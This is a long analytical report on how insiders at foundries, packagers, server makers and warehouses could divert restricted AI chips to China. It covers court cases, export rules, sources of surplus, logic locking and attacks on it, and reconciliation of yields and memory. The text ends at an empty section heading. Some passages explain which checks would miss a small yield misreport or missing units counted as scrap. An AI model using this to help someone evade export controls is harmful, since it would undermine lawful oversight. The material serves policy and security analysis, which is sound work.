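# Diversion of AI chips by insiders: surplus production, release notes, theft and smuggling

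## How AI chips are made, counted and released

AI chips, or AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100 and B300, are processors built for training and running AI models. The United States restricts their sale to China, supply falls short of demand almost everywhere, and a trade has grown in supplying buyers who cannot order them openly. That trade depends heavily on diversion, which means sending goods to a person or place other than the one declared or permitted. Some people prosecutors accuse of diversion are outsiders who set up a company and try to buy chips. Others are insiders, meaning employees, directors or contractors whose jobs give them access to chips, stock records, sales approvals or inspections. The basic question is what insiders can do that outside smugglers cannot.

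Two American criminal cases suggest part of the answer. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes allegations that three men, Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, who had no chips of their own, tried to buy some for customers in China. In October 2023 English allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million, or about $227,000 each. Of these, 600 held chips that needed an export licence for China. The group allegedly faked the end-user statements (a buyer's signed declaration of who will use the goods, and where) and presented companies in Thailand as the buyers. One company's compliance checks stopped the purchase. The group then tried to buy another 500 servers, but that deal also failed.

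In March 2026 federal prosecutors announced the arrest of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro who sat on its board and worked in business development. They accuse him of using a front company in Southeast Asia to get Supermicro machines into China, in a scheme that Gerut puts at $2.5 billion. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors did not charge Supermicro itself.

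If both sets of allegations are right, the outsiders had to get past a compliance department, while the insider already worked for the seller. Two cases are weak evidence for a general rule, though, and outsiders sometimes get through. In a Florida case that Gerut also describes, prosecutors told the court that a fake property company in Tampa got 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025. The Supermicro allegation is much larger in scale.

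Vouching for a customer is one way an insider can help divert chips. In principle, a stock clerk could also alter a count, or a warehouse manager could sign a false release note. A release note is the document or system entry that authorises goods to leave a factory, warehouse or bonded store. An insider's place in the production path determines what they could take and who would notice.

### From wafer to customer

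Nvidia designs its accelerators, and other companies manufacture them. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs), produces the silicon. It fabricates roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS. TSMC prints many copies of the processor onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Test equipment then probes each copy and records on a map of the wafer which ones work. A saw cuts the wafer into dies, the individual pieces of silicon that sit at the centre of finished chips. The share of dies that pass the test is called the yield. Engineers also use "yield" for the share of finished packages that pass later tests.

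Good dies may then pile up before they are packaged. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a die is fabricated roughly 16 weeks before the chip ships and packaged roughly 8 weeks before. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, a set of production estimates, counts Blackwell chips (the Nvidia generation after the H100's, Hopper) that were only finished silicon at the end of the third quarter of 2025, with no memory or package. An accelerator cannot work without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor die. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM in quantity.

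The packager attaches the memory stacks and the processor dies that have passed their tests ("known good" dies) to an interposer, a layer that carries the wiring between them. SemiAnalysis' *AI Expansion Supply Chain Analysis* describes this process for CoWoS, the TSMC method that nearly every major AI chip uses. SemiAnalysis' *AI Capacity Constraints* explains that an H100 package has seven positions, with one processor die in the middle and five working memory stacks and a blank piece of silicon around it. TechInsights (2025) took apart the later B200 and found two dies' worth of TSMC processor silicon and eight SK Hynix memory stacks, each with eight memory dies on top of a controller die. A B200 package, which everyone further down the supply chain counts as one chip, therefore contains at least 74 pieces of silicon from two manufacturers.

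TSMC does most of this packaging itself, but Nvidia has other suppliers for similar work, including Amkor, ASE's subsidiary SPIL and Samsung, according to SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked*. Some silicon may therefore pass from one company to another between fabrication and packaging. After packaging, a machine powers up each package in a final test and sorts it as a pass, a lower grade or a reject.

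Contract manufacturers then mount the packages on boards. For years the standard data-centre product was a board with eight accelerators, which a server maker built into a machine. Newer systems fill a whole rack. Nvidia describes its Blackwell design as 72 accelerators and 36 ordinary processors linked together. A delivery note can list this rack as one item, although the accelerators alone contain 144 processor dies and 576 stacks of memory. *GB200 Hardware Architecture* (Patel, Chu and Tseng, 2024) reports that the supposedly standard rack comes in dozens of variants, so a clerk cannot assume that two racks contain the same parts.

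Ownership and custody vary from contract to contract. The usual pattern is roughly this:

| Stage | Usual owner | Who holds the goods | Unit counted | Record that passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication and wafer test | Foundry, until the designer takes delivery | Foundry | Wafer | Lot number and map of good dies |
| Die storage | Designer | Foundry, packager or storage contractor | Die | Stock balance by lot |
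| Packaging with memory | Designer | Packager | Package | Work order: dies and memory in, packages out |
| Final test | Designer | Packager or test contractor | Package, by grade | Test log |
| Board assembly | Designer or board maker | Contract manufacturer | Board | Board serial number and parts list |
| Server assembly | Server maker | Server maker | Server or rack | Server serial number and packing list |
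| Distribution | Server maker or distributor | Warehouse or freight company | Server or carton | Invoice, end-user statement, release note |
| Use | Customer | Data centre | Server | Customer's own asset register |

The designer, foundry, packager, assembler and distributor are usually different companies, and each records what it receives and sends out. Within one company, reconciliation (comparing records of what came in, what went out and what remains) can show that units are missing. Reconciliation is harder across the whole path because the unit being counted changes at almost every step, from wafers to servers, and some losses are normal, so 500 wafers do not produce a fixed number of servers. Tracing one accelerator from end to end would require joining the records of half a dozen firms, several of which have commercial reasons to keep their yields private. Cancelled orders, spares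 and rejects that still work make the count harder still.

Outsiders can only estimate how many chips Nvidia and AMD hold. The companies report inventory in dollars, under raw materials, work in progress and finished goods, so Epoch AI has to convert those amounts into chips. For work in progress, it assumes that half the units are bare dies and half are complete packages, and says that public filings do not show the true mix. Nvidia's managers know more than this, and the difficulty of counting from outside is not evidence that any chips are missing.

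A chip designer knows less about where its chips are once it has sold them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that the company sells chips to computer makers, who combine them with other firms' components and sell the machines to data centres or cloud providers. Huang called this supply chain "very complicated" and acknowledged that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Nvidia's *Segment Information* lists board makers, distributors and contract manufacturers among the company's "direct customers". It also gives Nvidia's estimate that end customers in the United States and Europe accounted for 76 percent of its fiscal 2026 data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan. Nvidia has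 to estimate this share because it knows whom it invoiced but must work out where the machines went.

Google and Amazon have a shorter path because they design accelerators mainly for their own data centres. Their manufacturing partners hold the stock of finished chips. Epoch AI lists Broadcom among the outside firms that help develop Google's chips, and Marvell and Alchip among those that help develop Amazon's.

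### Theft, diversion and smuggling

Theft, diversion and smuggling are different acts with different victims, though news reports often use the words interchangeably. Theft is taking goods from their owner. Diversion, in most of the public cases, is a sale in which the owner is paid but given a false account of who will use the goods or where. Smuggling is moving goods across a border illegally.

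Theft, diversion and smuggling can each happen alone. A warehouse worker who takes a box of accelerators and sells it across town has committed only theft. A pass-through company is a firm that buys as the declared user and sends the goods on to someone else. If it takes delivery in Bangkok and hands the servers to an undeclared user in the same city, that is diversion but not smuggling, because the goods have crossed no border since the declared delivery. A company that buys servers honestly and ships them to China without a licence two years later is smuggling.

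Most of the American cases combine diversion with smuggling. Prosecutors say Zheng, Kelly and English planned to deceive a seller and then send the servers on to China. The seller would have been paid its $170 million, so the plan did not involve theft. The allegation against Liaw also combines diversion and smuggling. A scheme that included theft as well would start with stolen goods, give them false papers and export them.

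A competent stock reconciliation should detect theft, but it would miss a diverted sale because the seller's books still balance. The servers were shipped, the money arrived, and the paperwork names a customer. Only a check on the customer would reveal the diversion, and by then the seller no longer owns the servers. Huang testified that Nvidia first became suspicious of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based client, when Megaspeed would not let visiting Nvidia staff inspect servers still in their boxes. Nvidia then stopped further shipments. US investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China; Nvidia and Megaspeed both deny wrongdoing.

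Remote access lets a Chinese developer use restricted chips without moving them, by renting computing time on chips in, say, Malaysia. The chips stay at their declared location, so this is neither theft nor smuggling, and it is not diversion either if the data centre declared its customers truthfully. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, lists smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access as separate concerns.

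### US export rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China on 7 October 2022. It tightened the rules a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which changed the performance thresholds and required exporters to notify the government about some chips just below them. The update also extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they take delivery. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, summarises this and other measures against circumvention. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory.

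In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a tiered worldwide licensing system, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In April 2025 the government had also halted exports of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to fit the earlier limits. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge as a result, according to TheEnergyMag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). In July the administration told Nvidia that it could resume exports, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

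The larger loosening came on 15 January 2026. Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had presumed that it would refuse any application to send chips of the H200's class to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS considers such applications case by case if the chip stays below a total processing performance of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total processing performance is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The H200, the strongest of the Hopper family, scores a little under 16,000 and qualifies. The B200 exceeds both limits.

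Under the licence conditions, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received. The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment. Because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, licensed chips must enter the United States before going to China, and they incur a 25 percent US tariff on entry.

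Every chip above the control thresholds, including the H200, still needs a licence for China, but the chance of getting one changed in 2026. BIS now weighs each application for H200-class and weaker chips individually. It still presumes refusal for anything stronger, including the Blackwell generation's main products. It also presumes refusal for Chinese-owned companies abroad, even for an H200. BIS guidance from May 2026 repeated that these companies need a licence wherever they are. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* traces that requirement to November 2023.

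Few licensed chips shipped at first. House records list approvals for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). The first H200s reached China in August. By then much of the resistance to the sales came from China, because Beijing wants its companies to depend less on American technology. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each buyer had to keep most of its allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending 25 October, then stopped shipping without giving a reason (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

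Under the most recent tightening of the rules, exporters have needed a licence since 19 November 2026 to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the user has a US parent or headquarters. A separate requirement covers chips for data centres that give Chinese-owned companies remote access to more than 12 million points of total processing performance, or about 760 H200s. BIS also formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

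The list of countries is probably the important part for diversion. Before November, a seller with a plausible Thai or Malaysian customer could generally ship without asking BIS, so only the seller had to believe a false end-user statement. Now, in most cases, a licensing officer has to believe it too. All the cases that have reached court so far date from before November.

### The price gap

There is no published price list for the grey market, meaning sales outside the maker's authorised channels, and most public information about its margins comes from the messages of people whom prosecutors have accused. In 2024 Kelly allegedly described the business as "lucrative", with millions in profit on each order, and the three men allegedly tracked the chips' value in China in a group chat. Greg Thomas, whose firm ChainSentry monitors grey markets in semiconductors, told Gerut that "the money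 is just too good" and that export controls had created an artificial scarcity.

Chips would be scarce even without the controls. Computer hardware normally gets cheaper with age, but CNAS found that renting an H100, a chip from 2023, cost more in spring 2026 than it had several years earlier. TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand was about three times what the company could produce. Nvidia reportedly asked TSMC for more capacity and did not get it. Because sellers can choose whom to supply, an outsider with cash and a forged letter still has to persuade one of them to sell.

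An insider may have a say in that choice and can then profit from the price gap. Suppose a sales executive approves an order from a pass-through company at the ordinary price. The company resells the servers in China for more, and it can share the difference with the executive. The employer has lost no money on the deal and may even credit the executive with strong sales. A thief keeps the whole resale price, but leaves the inventory short and can seldom repeat the theft many times. On incentives alone, one would expect large insider schemes to run through sales offices more than through loading docks. This inference from the rewards doesn't prove anything about any defendant's motives.

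Nvidia provides no service or support for diverted systems and argues that they are worth less than buyers think. A spokesperson called unlawful diversion "a recipe for failure". Lack of support is a serious handicap for a rack of 72 linked accelerators and must lower what a careful buyer will pay, but it has not stopped attempts at diversion.

Licensed sales ought to reduce the premium on the H200, since a Chinese company that can buy legally has little reason to pay a smuggler. So far, though, the legal supply on the mainland has been small. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The H200 premium now depends as much on Beijing's import policy as on Washington's licences. Mainland buyers have almost no legal way to get Blackwell chips.

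## Where surplus chips come from and how they could go unrecorded

If someone steals an accelerator that a customer has ordered, the customer will ask where it is. This is less likely with surplus, which means chips or parts beyond what current orders need, including over-production, cancelled orders, spares, returns, and rejects that still work. Large chip companies have some surplus for ordinary commercial reasons, and an insider could exploit it only if the records were wrong or nobody checked them against the actual stock.

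The evidence here comes from engineers, company accounts and security researchers. It shows that someone could divert AI accelerators by hiding surplus at a foundry or packaging plant, but it doesn't document any case of this happening.

### Ordinary sources of surplus

A designer has to order wafers months before it knows how many dies will work. Epoch AI puts the yield of advanced processor dies at 50 to 85 percent, with lower yields for larger dies. If a wafer has room for 60 dies, a designer that needs 10,000 good ones must order 334 wafers at the bottom of that range and 197 at the top. Engineers can usually narrow the range using data from earlier production. But a designer that plans for a 65 percent yield and gets 70 still ends up with about 8 percent more good dies than it wanted.

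Those extra dies are stored with the ones awaiting packaging. Epoch AI assumes here that about 30 percent of Nvidia's unfinished units are bare dies, because a die spends one to four weeks in wafer testing and cutting, then about eight weeks in packaging and final test. Its other model assumes 50 percent. Nvidia valued its work in progress at $8.8 billion in January 2026, so the difference between the two assumptions could be a very large number of dies.

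Rejects are harder to classify. Big processors contain many copies of the same computing unit, so a designer can often switch off a few faulty ones and sell the chip as a lower grade. A part can also fail a test because it runs too hot or too slowly, yet still compute correctly. According to *Counterfeit Integrated Circuits* (Guin, Huang and colleagues, 2014), a survey of fake and illicit components, such parts reach the market when someone in the supply chain knowingly sells them or when a thief does. A buyer who cannot get a new accelerator any other way may well accept one that missed its specification.

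Packaging produces rejects too. Epoch AI puts packaging yields at 95 to 99 percent for Hopper chips and somewhat lower for Blackwell, whose packages are more complex. When a package fails, the packager discards it, including the processor dies and memory.

Engineering samples are early units that a chip designer uses for testing and lends to server makers so they can prepare their own products. Spares are units that a server maker or data centre keeps to replace failed ones. Both can move without an ordinary sale, so the only record of a unit may be a loan agreement or a line in a laboratory's equipment list. There are no good public counts of either for AI chips.

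Customer returns at least leave a trace in company accounts. In its *Form 10-Q* (2025) for the quarter ending 27 April 2025, Nvidia estimated its warranty liabilities at $2.1 billion, up from $1.3 billion three months earlier and about $500 million a year earlier. These sums cover expected costs across all its products, so they don't show how many chips were returned. Some hardware is returned, though, and a repaired board is a working board that no customer has ordered.

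Cancelled orders can leave a contract manufacturer with parts it bought for a product it will no longer build. Nvidia, for example, lets contract manufacturers buy parts according to its criteria, and it can sometimes cancel, reschedule or adjust these arrangements before placing a firm order. In April 2025, Nvidia had $29.8 billion of outstanding commitments for inventory and manufacturing capacity.

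Surpluses can also arise when demand is weak. AMD's MI325X accelerator sold less well than expected, according to Epoch AI, and the value of AMD's inventory of finished goods roughly doubled during 2025, from $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion. Those figures include ordinary processors as well as AI chips.

### Stock stranded by a rule change

Nvidia's H20 is the clearest example of surplus in the public record. Nvidia (2025) told investors that the chip had no market outside China and that the April 2025 restriction gave the company no grace period to sell the chips it had already made.

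According to Nvidia's quarterly filing, the $4.5 billion charge that followed included $1.9 billion for H20 products in stock and $2.6 billion for orders that Nvidia had placed with suppliers and no longer needed. The whole charge is often mistakenly described as the value of unsold chips.

Epoch AI divided the $1.9 billion by its estimate of what an H20 costs to make and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which agrees with independent reports. At the $10,000 to $13,000 per chip that Epoch AI's sales estimates use for 2025, those chips would have sold for roughly $6 billion to $9 billion.

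Huang said at the time that Nvidia could neither sell nor repurpose the stock (Fortune, 2025), but the chips still worked. A write-down lowers the value of goods in the accounts without changing how many are in stock, so a proper stock count would still reveal a missing box. However, people may stop counting carefully, because an auditor looking for large dollar errors has little reason to spend a day on goods with almost no book value.

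Written-down chips can also regain value. In the second quarter of 2025, AMD wrote down $800 million of its MI308X, another accelerator restricted by the export rules. It reversed $360 million of that in the fourth quarter, after obtaining licences and selling some of the chips. Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks it was probably holding them for Chinese customers. Several hundred thousand working accelerators can therefore sit in stock for months while their owner waits for a government decision.

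### Overproduction and other counterfeits

All the surplus described so far is accidental. In hardware-security research, "overproduction" means that a contractor deliberately makes more units than the designer ordered and sells the extras. Guin and colleagues treat it as one of seven types of counterfeit. Their definition includes anything a contractor makes without authority, even a chip from the genuine production line.

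| Type | What someone has done |
|---|---|
| Recycled | Removed a used chip from a circuit board and sold it as new |
| Remarked | Replaced the markings, often to claim a higher grade |
| Overproduced | Made chips beyond the number in the contract |
| Out-of-spec or defective | Sold parts that failed a test |
| Cloned | Copied the design, by reverse engineering or from stolen files |
| Forged documentation | Falsified a certificate or revision history |
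| Tampered | Altered the chip, package or firmware, for instance to leak data |

Guin and colleagues reported that recycled and remarked chips accounted for more than 80 percent of counterfeit incidents at the time, which leaves a small share for overproduction among the cases people noticed. Overproduced chips are probably among the hardest to notice, because they have the same silicon as legitimate ones and may have passed the same tests. The figure also covers electronic components in general, many of them cheap and old, so it is a poor guide to AI accelerators.

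A dispute between Xilinx, a chip designer, and Flextronics, a contract manufacturer, involved something close to overproduction. *Counterfeit Integrated Circuits* (Forte and Chakraborty, 2018), a tutorial with the same title as the survey, diagrams the alleged scheme. In the diagram, Flextronics gets a low price on 50,000 chips by saying they are for a favoured Xilinx customer. It uses 10,000 for that customer and sells the other 40,000 to someone else at a higher price.

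Xilinx sold all of these chips, which were not AI chips, but had false information about where most of them were going. The case is therefore closer to diversion through a pass-through company than to secret production. The same is true of the chips that TSMC made for a false customer.

### How metering and locking work

Hardware metering is a family of methods that let a designer identify, and sometimes control, every working chip made from its design. In AI governance, "metering" can also mean counting the calculations a chip performs, as it does in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

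Passive metering gives each chip an identity, either a stored serial number or a physical unclonable function, which is a circuit whose response to a given input depends on tiny accidental differences between chips. The designer records the identities of authorised chips in a database. If a chip's identity is not in the database, someone made it without permission. This only works if someone checks, and a buyer who knows the chips are illicit has no reason to.

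Active metering keeps the chip from working until the designer unlocks it. The most studied method is logic locking, which Hensoldt Cyber (2026) explains in a study of supply-chain security for Germany's Cyberagentur, a government agency that funds security research. The process goes roughly like this:

1. The designer's software adds extra logic gates to the finished circuit. Each has an input for one bit of a secret key.
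2. The designer sends the locked design to the foundry and keeps the key.
3. The foundry and packager make and test the chips, which they can do without the key.
4. The chips go back to the designer, who writes the key into permanent memory on each one.
5. The designer counts how many chips it has activated.

An extra XOR gate passes a signal unchanged if its key bit is 0 and flips it if the bit is 1. An extra XNOR gate does the reverse. *Implementing Homomorphic Encryption-Based Logic Locking in System-on-Chip Designs* (2026) gives the example of a small selector circuit with one gate of each type, which works correctly only with the key 0, 1. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. A foundry that runs extra wafers without the key gets chips that give wrong answers. *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight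 Cryptography* (2026) calls such overproduction "futile".

If every chip has the same key, though, anyone who learns it can unlock the entire surplus. Guin and colleagues point out that even with metering, a dishonest foundry can understate its yield and sell the working chips it reported as failures. This could happen, for example, if the designer issues keys before testing and then takes the foundry's word for which chips failed.

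They describe a stricter method, the secure split test, that deals with both problems. Each die generates its own random number and stores it permanently. The foundry sends this number to the designer, whose server returns a test key for that die. The foundry runs the test and sends back the response, and the designer decides whether the die has passed. The packager and the designer repeat a similar exchange after assembly. The designer issues a final key only after this second exchange, and the key has to match the random number inside that die. A foundry could still keep dies back and say that they were bad, but it would never receive the final keys for them.

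Locking therefore means trusting the designer's key server and its staff instead of the foundry's count. An employee who could issue extra final keys would be as useful to a thief as a dishonest test engineer is now. The server's log of issued keys would at least give an auditor one list to compare with shipments.

### Attacks on locking

Researchers have broken many locking schemes. In 2015 a group introduced an attack based on SAT solvers, programs that search for values that make a logical formula true. The attacker needs the locked design and one activated chip, which they can buy if the product is mass-market. The solver compares the chip's outputs with the design and rules out wrong keys until it finds one that works. According to Hensoldt Cyber, every scheme published before 2015 was vulnerable.

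Later schemes resist this attack by making a wrong key cause very few errors, so each comparison rules out very few keys. This seems poorly suited to preventing overproduction in particular, since a chip with a wrong key would still give the right answer nearly all the time and might still sell. Researchers now combine these schemes with older ones that cause more errors.

Another group of attacks needs no working chip. Karn, Mankali and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logic Encryption*, describe machine-learning programs that predict the key from the structure of the locked circuit, sometimes with up to 100 percent accuracy. They conclude that later work has challenged most existing schemes. Their own alternative encrypts the description of the circuit and resists several of these attacks better, but they tested it on two old sets of small benchmark circuits.

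An attacker can also try to extract the locking key from an activated chip, because every such chip has to store it. Hensoldt Cyber believes some form of physical attack can always recover it. Locking can even create new weaknesses. In *The Impact of Logic Locking on Confidentiality*, Reimann, Rezunov and colleagues (2025) locked several encryption circuits and found that a single maliciously chosen wrong locking key could expose more than 70 percent of the encryption key.

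Locking still has some value despite these results. A factory insider who wants to sell a few hundred spare chips may not have a research laboratory, and an attack that takes weeks of expert work on each chip would use up much of the profit. But if a million chips share one key, an attack that recovers it could unlock all of them.

There is no public evidence that any AI accelerator on sale uses logic locking to prevent overproduction. Hensoldt Cyber describes its MiG-V, which is not an AI chip, as the first fully logic-locked commercial processor. Academic tests have also used far smaller designs than AI chips. *SCONE* (Han, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reports a 350-fold improvement in scalability on a processor with 16,000 gates, or 64,000 transistors at four per gate. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, over a million times as many.

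Instead of locking the whole chip, a designer could spread thousands of small security blocks through it, as Petrie (2025) proposes for future accelerators in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. Each block would control an essential operation, such as routing data, and stop it when the block's allowance ran out. The allowance would start at zero whenever the chip powered on, and only a signed licence from an authorised body could top it up. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100-sized die.

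Once the authoriser refused to renew its licence, such a chip would be useless to someone who had stolen it from a warehouse or bought it under a false name. Activation at the factory doesn't provide this protection, because the chip stays unlocked after the designer activates it. Petrie's scheme would still depend on guarding the signing keys, and he suggests requiring several independent parties to approve their use. The design is for future chips, so it would not protect the millions already sold.

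### An illustrative yield error

Without locking, a designer depends heavily on the foundry's record of how many dies passed. As a hypothetical example, suppose a foundry processes 1,000 wafers with 60 die sites each. The true yield is 70 percent, but someone records 69 percent.

| | True | Recorded | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die sites | 60,000 | 60,000 | 0 |
| Yield | 70% | 69% | 1 point |
| Good dies | 42,000 | 41,400 | 600 |
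| Accelerators with two dies each | 21,000 | 20,700 | 300 |

The 600 hidden dies are enough for at most 300 accelerators, which would fill 37 servers with eight accelerators each. The actual number would be lower because some of the packages would fail.

If each die failed independently, chance would typically move the number of working dies by about 112 in either direction (one standard deviation). A shortfall of 600 is more than five times that, so it would stand out to someone who knew that the true yield was 70 percent. In practice, nobody knows the true yield that exactly. Defects tend to cluster, and yields drift as engineers adjust the process.

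The error is also much harder to see in small batches. Wafers usually travel in lots of 25, and a one-point error removes only 15 dies from a lot, while chance alone causes a variation of about 18. An auditor checking one lot at a time would probably find nothing. Pooling all 40 lots and comparing them with independent test data would be much more likely to reveal the error.

Huang quoted a price of $30,000 to $40,000 for a B200 in March 2024, so the 300 accelerators would be worth $9 million to $12 million. That would be a serious theft, but it is less than half a percent of the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro allegation. Reaching $2.5 billion through false yields would require hundreds of times as many wafers or a far larger error, and either would be much harder to hide.

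### Checking dies against memory and packaging

Hidden dies are of little use on their own. With eight memory stacks per accelerator, as in a B200, the 300 accelerators in the example also need 2,400 stacks of high-bandwidth memory and time on an advanced packaging line. Finding someone to supply the memory would be harder than paying for it, since the 57,600 gigabytes would cost about $600,000 to $1.2 million at Epoch AI's rough price of $10 to $20 per gigabyte.

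Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used around 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025, and 87 percent of TSMC's capacity for CoWoS packaging. They used only about 10 percent of its advanced processor silicon, because phones and other products compete for the same wafers. By the last quarter of 2025 their share of the memory had reached 97 percent, and SK Hynix and Micron had sold out for the year. Silicon is probably the easiest of the three main inputs to lose track of, since an unexplained order for 2,400 memory stacks would be much more conspicuous.

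This allows reconciliation across materials as well as within one set of records. In its simplest form the check at a packaging plant is:

*stacks received = stacks in good packages + stacks in failed packages + stacks still in store*

Leaving failures aside, the 20,700 accelerators recorded in the example should use 165,600 memory stacks. If the plant built 21,000, it used 168,000 stacks, and 2,400 are unaccounted for. The memory maker keeps its own delivery records, so an insider who can alter the foundry's yield figures cannot hide the gap without help from the packager or a second, unrecorded source of memory.

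Some memory exists outside these accounts. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung exported about 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese companies in December 2024, just before American controls on it took effect. Epoch AI assumes that most of these stacks were an older type. Blackwell chips use a newer one, so the stockpile probably would not help someone with hidden Blackwell dies, but it weakens the argument as it applies to older designs.

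Failed packages are a more general problem for the check. If 1 to 5 percent of packages normally fail, a plant that builds 21,000 can expect 210 to 1,050 failures, so 300 missing accelerators could be passed off as failures. The check depends on an accurate count of scrap, so someone independent has to see the failed packages and watch their destruction. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) raises a similar concern about elimination facilities, where an operator could falsely report that it had melted down chips.

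Research on arms-control treaties covers this kind of accounting in more depth than the public literature on corporate theft does. The 2023 paper considers a country that declares its chip-making machines honestly but under-reports what they produce. It suggests instruments on the machines, checks on purchases of materials, and continuous monitoring of what leaves the plant. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds inventory audits and interviews with employees. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), tracking is feasible because so few companies do advanced packaging or make the memory. These proposals are for agreements between governments and assume that inspectors have a right of entry, which a chip designer may not have at its suppliers' plants.

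A chip designer could do a smaller version of this accounting without a treaty. Epoch AI assumes that high-bandwidth memory makes up 30 to 70 percent of the value of the raw materials Nvidia holds for its AI chips. If that is right, Nvidia buys much of the memory itself and already knows how much it has bought. To compare that with how much was used, it would need the packager's figures for good and failed packages. Nvidia does not publish whether or how often it makes this comparison.

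## Release notes and the checks on goods leaving a site

Someone who has hidden surplus in the records still has to get it out of the building. At most factories and warehouses, goods can leave only with a release note. English-speaking sites may call it a gate pass, a goods-issue slip or a delivery order. In Taiwan it is a 放行單 (roughly "let-pass slip") and in Korea a 출고증 ("warehouse-exit certificate"). "Delivery order" can also mean a shipping company's instruction to hand over imported cargo, so the term may refer to different documents in different court files.

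### From sales order to delivery

Procedures vary between companies, but a server sold for export usually goes through something like these steps:

| Step | What staff do | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Sales order | Sales staff enter the customer, product, quantity and price | The customer wants the goods for itself |
| Credit and export approval | Finance checks that the customer can pay; compliance staff check names and licences | The end-user statement is true |
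| Picking list | The warehouse system lists the units to collect | The order is genuine |
| Serial-number scan | A picker scans each unit against the order | The label matches the contents |
| Release note | A supervisor authorises departure | Everyone earlier was honest |
| Gate check | A guard compares the load with the note | The reason on the note is true |
| Carrier's receipt | The driver signs for the boxes | The boxes contain what the papers list |
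| Customs declaration | The exporter or its agent states the goods, value and destination | The exporter's account of the sale |
| Delivery confirmation | Someone at the destination signs | That person works for the declared user |

Export approval is the only step at which somebody checks whether the stated user is real, and a compliance check of this kind allegedly stopped Zheng, Kelly and English. The credit check doesn't help much, because a diverter is usually willing to pay. After export approval, staff mostly compare goods with documents, so a picker who collects the right server for a false order and a guard who lets it out have both done their jobs correctly.

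### Standards for warehouses and chip factories

The best-known standard for secure warehouses comes from the Transported Asset Protection Association (TAPA), a group of manufacturers, logistics companies and police forces that tries to reduce cargo theft. TAPA certifies each warehouse separately at one of three levels, which BSI's *Transported Asset Protection Association (TAPA) Certification* describes as elevated (A), moderate (B) and standard (C) protection. Owners of valuable goods can require a particular level in their contracts with warehouse operators.

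TAPA revised the standard this year, and the new version took effect on 15 September, according to *TAPA EMEA updates supply chain security standards* (Kühl, 2026). Auditors can still approve certificates under the old version, *Facility Security Requirements* (2023), until the end of December. Those certificates last three years, according to the certification company DQS, so some warehouses will follow the 2023 rules until late 2029.

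ISO 28000, an international standard for supply-chain security, is broader and less specific. A company assesses its own risks, which can include terrorism and natural disasters as well as theft, and sets up a management system to deal with them. Each company therefore decides whether its system covers false releases by its own staff. NIST SP 800-161, from the US standards agency, deals with cybersecurity risks in supply chains and mostly helps buyers avoid compromised or counterfeit products.

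The Joint Interpretation Library's *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2023) sets some of the strictest public rules for chip factories, but it applies to sites that make security chips, such as those in smart cards. Government agencies from six European countries support it, and the EU's cybersecurity certification scheme adopted an earlier version, published as ENISA's *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2023). The rules mainly protect a chip's secrets and prevent tampering. Most of these precautions would also make sense for accelerators that thieves want to resell, but there is no public evidence that accelerator makers follow them.

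### Separate people for separate steps

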